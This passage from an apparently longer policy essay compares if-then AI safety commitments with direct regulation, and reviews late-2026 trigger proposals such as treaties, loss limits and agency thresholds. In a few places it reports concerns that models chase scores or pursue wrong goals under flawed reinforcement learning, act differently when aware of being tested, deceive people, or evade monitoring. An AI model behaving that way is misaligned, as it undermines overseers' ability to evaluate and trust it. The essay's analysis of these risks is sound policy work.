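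SB 1047 is an awkward example for either side because it combined direct regulation with something close to an if-then rule, and its popularity in the legislature does not show which part legislators wanted. As Habryka said, a court can hold a developer liable after a disaster without any earlier test. But the bill also required developers to assess whether a model could cause a disaster, and forbade them to release it if the risk was unreasonable. Developers would probably have needed capability evaluations to make that assessment.

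Karnofsky said he had seen roughly no appetite for limiting the size of training runs or for slowing AI down immediately. The compute thresholds that passed imposed only duties such as reporting. Habryka replied that he was comparing if-then commitments with a wide range of measures that slow development, not with a sudden pause, which he had never thought feasible in 2023. These measures included bans on new data centres, taxes and tariffs on AI chips, extensive audits, liability and partial nationalisation.

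Karnofsky thought this comparison unfair because it set a very broad category against one narrow proposal. He suggested comparing either two narrow goals (laws meant to slow AI and laws built on company scaling policies) or two broad approaches (direct regulation and testing for danger and responding to it). He thought the side based on testing had made more progress in both comparisons. The categories also overlap. Habryka listed audits as direct regulation, but the audits in Illinois will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so Karnofsky could count them too.

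Public opinion offers some support for Habryka's view. Chan wrote in Part 3 that the public had broadly supported SB 1047, and that voters in both parties seemed to want slower development of dangerous AI. He attributed the public's scepticism to everyday concerns such as power use and lost jobs rather than fear of catastrophe.

People with those concerns might support limits on data centres, but a company could address some of the concerns by paying for its own power and still train the same models. People may therefore support direct regulation for reasons other than reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

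In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and others have called for a moratorium on data centre construction, but none has passed. Habryka thought many supporters of such proposals had confused ideas about environmental harm, but that most were reacting to a general feeling that AI was frightening and bad, which he considered fairly reasonable. A commenter under Chan's Part 3 doubted that this feeling would help. The commenter thought the AI policies most people wanted would at best do little about the risk of extinction, and might make useful laws harder to pass later. The commenter also feared that one party would become firmly pro-AI before the 2028 election, and that attacks such as the Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman would turn the public against people concerned about safety.

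Public concern has so far produced few laws that directly restrict AI models. The enacted rules about models mostly cover testing, publishing and reporting, which supports Karnofsky's view. But this does not show what would have happened if advocates had put their effort into direct regulation from 2023. If most money and talent went to evaluations and company policies, as Habryka believes, fewer people were working on direct regulation, and we should expect fewer laws as a result. Habryka also said that buy-in takes time to build, and that he would have been surprised if many concrete measures had already passed.

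The two men disagreed less about when AI development should stop. In hindsight, Karnofsky thought a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point implied by Anthropic's first policy, because it would have kept researchers from studying more capable models while reducing the risk of catastrophe very little. Habryka said he would probably have chosen to halt at about the capabilities he now expected in early 2027. Two years before saying this, he would have predicted that those capabilities were more than three years away. He would have supported a short pause earlier, mainly because it would have made later ones more likely. In practice, they disagreed about when to start asking for restrictions. Habryka wanted to start long before they were needed because he expected agreement to take years.

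### Two measures of success

Habryka judged regulation by how much it slowed the growth of AI capabilities now and how much it improved the chances of slowing that growth later. Karnofsky wanted as much risk reduction as possible per unit of cost to the companies. He cared about cost because he thought expensive measures with small safety benefits would provoke a backlash and discredit the effort, not because he valued the companies' profits for their own sake.

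The same events look very different on these two measures.

| Development | Did it slow AI progress? | Did it change how companies manage risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Little, if at all | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Little, if at all | Yes, mainly by requiring them to publish and follow a policy |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Not visibly so far, though the Commission can restrict a model | Yes |
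| Proposed moratorium on data centres | Not so far, but it could if Congress passed it | No |

2026 was a bad year by Habryka's measure, regardless of how many safety policies companies published, because METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Better safeguards and the first outside reviews still count as progress by Karnofsky's measure.

Slower growth in capabilities can be a misleading measure of success, because a rule that slows only the most careful developers may reduce overall growth while making the remaining growth more dangerous. Counting improvements in company practice can also mislead, because many real improvements may still fall far short of what safety requires.

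How serious that shortfall is depends on how safeguards reduce the risk. Karnofsky said that he did not assume a "logistic success curve", on which modest improvements make almost no difference until safeguards are close to adequate. Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Let *x* be the amount of protection, on a scale from 0 to 20, and suppose companies raise it from 2 to 3. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is *x*/20, their work adds 5 percentage points. If it instead follows the S-shaped curve

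1/(1 + *e*<sup>10 − *x*</sup>),

the same work raises the chance from about 0.03 to 0.09 percent, a gain of less than a tenth of a point. Moving from 9 to 10 on that curve would add 23 points.

On the straight line, it makes sense to collect improvements that companies will accept, as Karnofsky recommended. On the curve, such improvements are nearly worthless unless they lead to much larger ones, and gaining enough time to reach the steep part matters far more. Karnofsky acknowledged to Habryka that someone with a certain view of the risk might consider all the progress from testing and transparency worthless.

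## Proposals that keep a trigger but change how it works

Some people who were disappointed with the first if-then commitments still want rules that take effect only under certain conditions. They have proposed changing who has to stop, what triggers the response, or who has to prove that a model is safe or dangerous.

### A treaty to halt together

In November 2024, Otto Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in an article for Time. He started from the if-then commitments that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had recommended in *Science*, but wanted states to make them. The signatories, including the United States and China, would agree to halt dangerous AI development together if it came too close to a loss of control. Government AI safety institutes would decide when the risk had become unacceptable. Barten wanted the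 agreement in place early because another breakthrough might let someone build human-level AI after only a few months of training.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compared the proposed treaty with other international proposals made since 2023. A treaty would address competition better than a company's promise, because no developer would have to stop alone and fall behind the others. But the institutes would still have to recognise when AI was too close to a loss of control, and their tests might be as ambiguous as the companies' tests.

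States would also be tempted to cheat for commercial or military advantage, and others might not notice. London Futurists' *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* discusses this problem. Many proposed agreements rely on monitoring large computing clusters. After Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had taken fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, the forum commenter backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that developers might soon be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models had probably used more.

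No such treaty exists, and the two countries whose participation matters most have shown little interest in slowing down. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Dario Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". There has been some smaller-scale cooperation, such as White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

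In June 2026, two Anthropic leaders also called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or temporarily pause AI development together (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic pledged that month to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, dismisses this pledge as one Anthropic would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse.

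### Promises that people would have made in 2020

In 2025, a writer on an internet forum proposed "retroactive if-then commitments", under which companies would do whatever they would have promised if they had written their commitments several years earlier. For example, someone writing in 2020 might have promised to pause AI development if a model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their goals. The forum writer argued that models had since done this, or nearly done it, so companies should pause until safety researchers agreed on what safeguards were needed and the companies had put them fully in place.

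The idea responds to a real problem. People can get used to an ability that would once have alarmed them, and companies can move a threshold as their models approach it. But nobody wrote the promise down, so nobody can check it. People choosing its wording now already know which abilities have appeared, so they can choose or avoid conditions that models have met.

A retroactive rule would also discard what developers have learned, such as Anthropic's conclusion that its first threshold for autonomous operation was too cautious. If Anthropic was right, restoring that threshold would burden developers without any benefit. Critics could avoid some of these problems by holding companies to their written promises, such as those in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

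The major developers have not adopted the idea. Its supporters think models have already met the conditions, so adopting it would mean pausing now, and anyone who opposes an immediate pause would probably oppose it too.

### Rules that rise with the risk

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy keeps capability thresholds, but much of the response to crossing them is set out as recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI notes, for example, that at the threshold for high-stakes sabotage, Anthropic itself commits to describing its models' capabilities and how it monitors them. Anthropic hopes that publicising the gaps between its practice and its recommendations will encourage better policy. Separating commitments from recommendations makes the company's promises easier to keep in a competitive market, but it leaves the stronger safeguards dependent on an agreement or a law.

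To help bring about such a law, Anthropic promised to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder" by 1 July 2026. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic said that models at the time needed transparency and basic oversight, and that more capable ones would need more rigorous outside testing, stronger incident reporting and deeper government oversight. It said the most advanced models might need rules closer to those for nuclear energy or finance than to those for software.

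Anthropic published its proposals about three weeks early. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The company's summary, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recommends these rules:

- Developers publish their test results and regular reports on their overall risk.
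- At least one qualified independent evaluator publishes a review of them.
- Developers protect their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders.
- The government can block or deter the release of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe, with penalties based on worldwide revenue.

The rules would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. They would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover well-funded companies whose revenue is below California's threshold.

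The summary suggests that policymakers begin with a lighter approach and adapt it as models and evaluators improve, but it doesn't specify a capability level at which the rules must become stricter. An if-then law would settle in advance when to tighten the rules, whereas under this approach someone would have to decide each time, and Amodei himself complained that legislation "moves very slowly".

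Congress has not enacted the proposal. The pending FRONTIER Act includes a similar power to stop a model, while the White House Accord does not.

### A number in place of a test

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a trigger based on a model's pretraining loss, which developers can measure much more precisely than how much the model would help someone with a weapon. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40 percent, and 0.70 to about 50 percent. Pachocki used the term perplexity, which is another way of expressing the same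 quantity.

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics after it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expected further abilities to emerge at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but did not know what they would be and thought OpenAI might not be testing for them.

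He proposed that developers agree on a limit and promise not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a monitor reads the reasoning a model writes before answering. Further limits would follow. A loss limit would catch more efficient training methods that a compute threshold misses, and developers could apply it without knowing which dangerous ability to look for.

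OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the proposal. But Pachocki did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he also set no first limit or date, and that Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable.

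Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and explaining why loss alone would make a poor limit. His main objection was that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and carry out tasks. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of loss with a capability index that combines many benchmarks:

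| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure. If they responded to a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, flawed training tasks could teach models to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic's larger models had shown less misaligned behaviour in its automated tests, though Kaplan acknowledged that models' growing awareness of being tested complicated this finding.

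Kaplan proposed combining several measures instead. Developers would use capability scores taken after all training, test directly whether models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies, and developers would wait before using a frontier model internally to build its successor. Combining measures would make it harder for developers to avoid the rule by improving a model in a way that a single number doesn't capture. It would also bring back some of the difficulties of capability evaluations, because developers would have to agree on what to do when the measures gave conflicting results.

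### A decision by a public agency

On 30 November, Amodei made the most detailed of the late-2026 proposals for taking decisions away from companies. He rejected a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable" but wanted a law that would slow frontier developers enough for safety work to keep up. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes a plan in which a qualified public agency would set capability thresholds. Regulators could then block the training or release of a model above a threshold if its safety had not improved to match. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's would check what companies were doing.

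This proposal is close to Karnofsky's original if-then commitment, but with an agency in charge of the threshold. It would bind domestic rivals and keep a company from rewriting the rule when its own model was affected. Amodei also wanted it to cover training and internal use, although Anthropic's June summary did not include these in what the government could block. But he gave no values for the thresholds, and the agency would face the same unclear test results that companies have faced.

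A second part of the proposal depends less on tests. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, except for safety work. The agency could extend the wait. The laboratory part of the Active Site trial took eight weeks, so a trial of that length would just fit, but only if researchers had already recruited the participants and could analyse the results quickly. The wait would not stop the company from selling the model.

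Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. It also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment first. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by then. This postponement resembles the delay Anthropic stopped promising in February, but the company decides for itself when to end it.

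Outsiders cannot easily check either measure. Tech Trenches notes that outsiders never saw the original training date, although Anthropic had also disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point about temporary slowdowns in September, telling Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions.

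In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports the call for mandatory reports and testing but doubts they will have much force. He thinks a company could game a required report, and cites the separate framework Anthropic wrote for California's law. He also says that AI companies promised embedded evaluators full access but have not given it, partly to protect trade secrets. Other critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) want a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

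### Proof of danger or proof of safety

Whoever makes the decision still needs a rule for unclear results. In Anthropic's weapons-planning trial of Claude Opus 4, the average score was 63 percent, plus or minus 13 points, so the threshold of 70 percent fell within the margin.

A rule could require new safeguards only if a test proves danger, meaning that the whole range lies above 70 percent. Opus 4 would not have needed new safeguards under that rule. It would have needed them under a rule that requires safeguards unless the developer proves safety, meaning that the whole range lies below 70 percent. With the same margin, the first rule takes effect at scores above 83 percent and the second at scores of 57 percent or more, so the second takes effect earlier as models improve.

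A developer that has to prove safety can gain from running a larger trial, while one that has to act only on proof of danger may prefer a small, inconclusive one. Quadrupling the number of participants would have roughly halved the margin, to 6.5 points. If the average had stayed at 63 percent, the top of the range would have been 69.5 percent, and Opus 4 would have passed this test under either rule. Even a very large trial would not show how well the written plans represent a real attack.

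A variation on the earlier example of the two legislators shows the political downside. They still put the chance of danger at 2 and 50 percent, and the harm and costs are the same. But now 40 percent of dangerous models look clearly dangerous in tests and the rest give unclear results, while half of harmless models look clearly safe and half give unclear results.

| Rule | Net benefit to the sceptic | Net benefit to the worried legislator |
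|---|---:|---:|
| Act on proof of danger | 0.2 | 17.5 |
| Act unless safety is shown | −3.6 | 42 |

The worried legislator strongly prefers the second rule because it catches every dangerous model. The sceptic expects it to impose safeguards on 49 harmless models for every two dangerous ones, and votes against it. With tests this unclear, the two legislators no longer support the same condition, although Open Philanthropy described conditional action as "compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress".

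The disagreement gets worse as models improve. If tests eventually give unclear results for every harmless model, the second rule requires safeguards for all of them. The sceptic then expects to lose 8.5, slightly more than the 8 lost under an immediate rule, because developers also pay for tests that exempt none of them.

A less burdensome response could persuade the sceptic to support the second rule again. If the burden of safeguards were 2 instead of 10 and they still prevented all the harm, the sceptic would expect a small gain of about 0.5 from the rule, even if half of harmless models gave unclear results. A short waiting period might be that light a burden, but it is unlikely to prevent all the harm.
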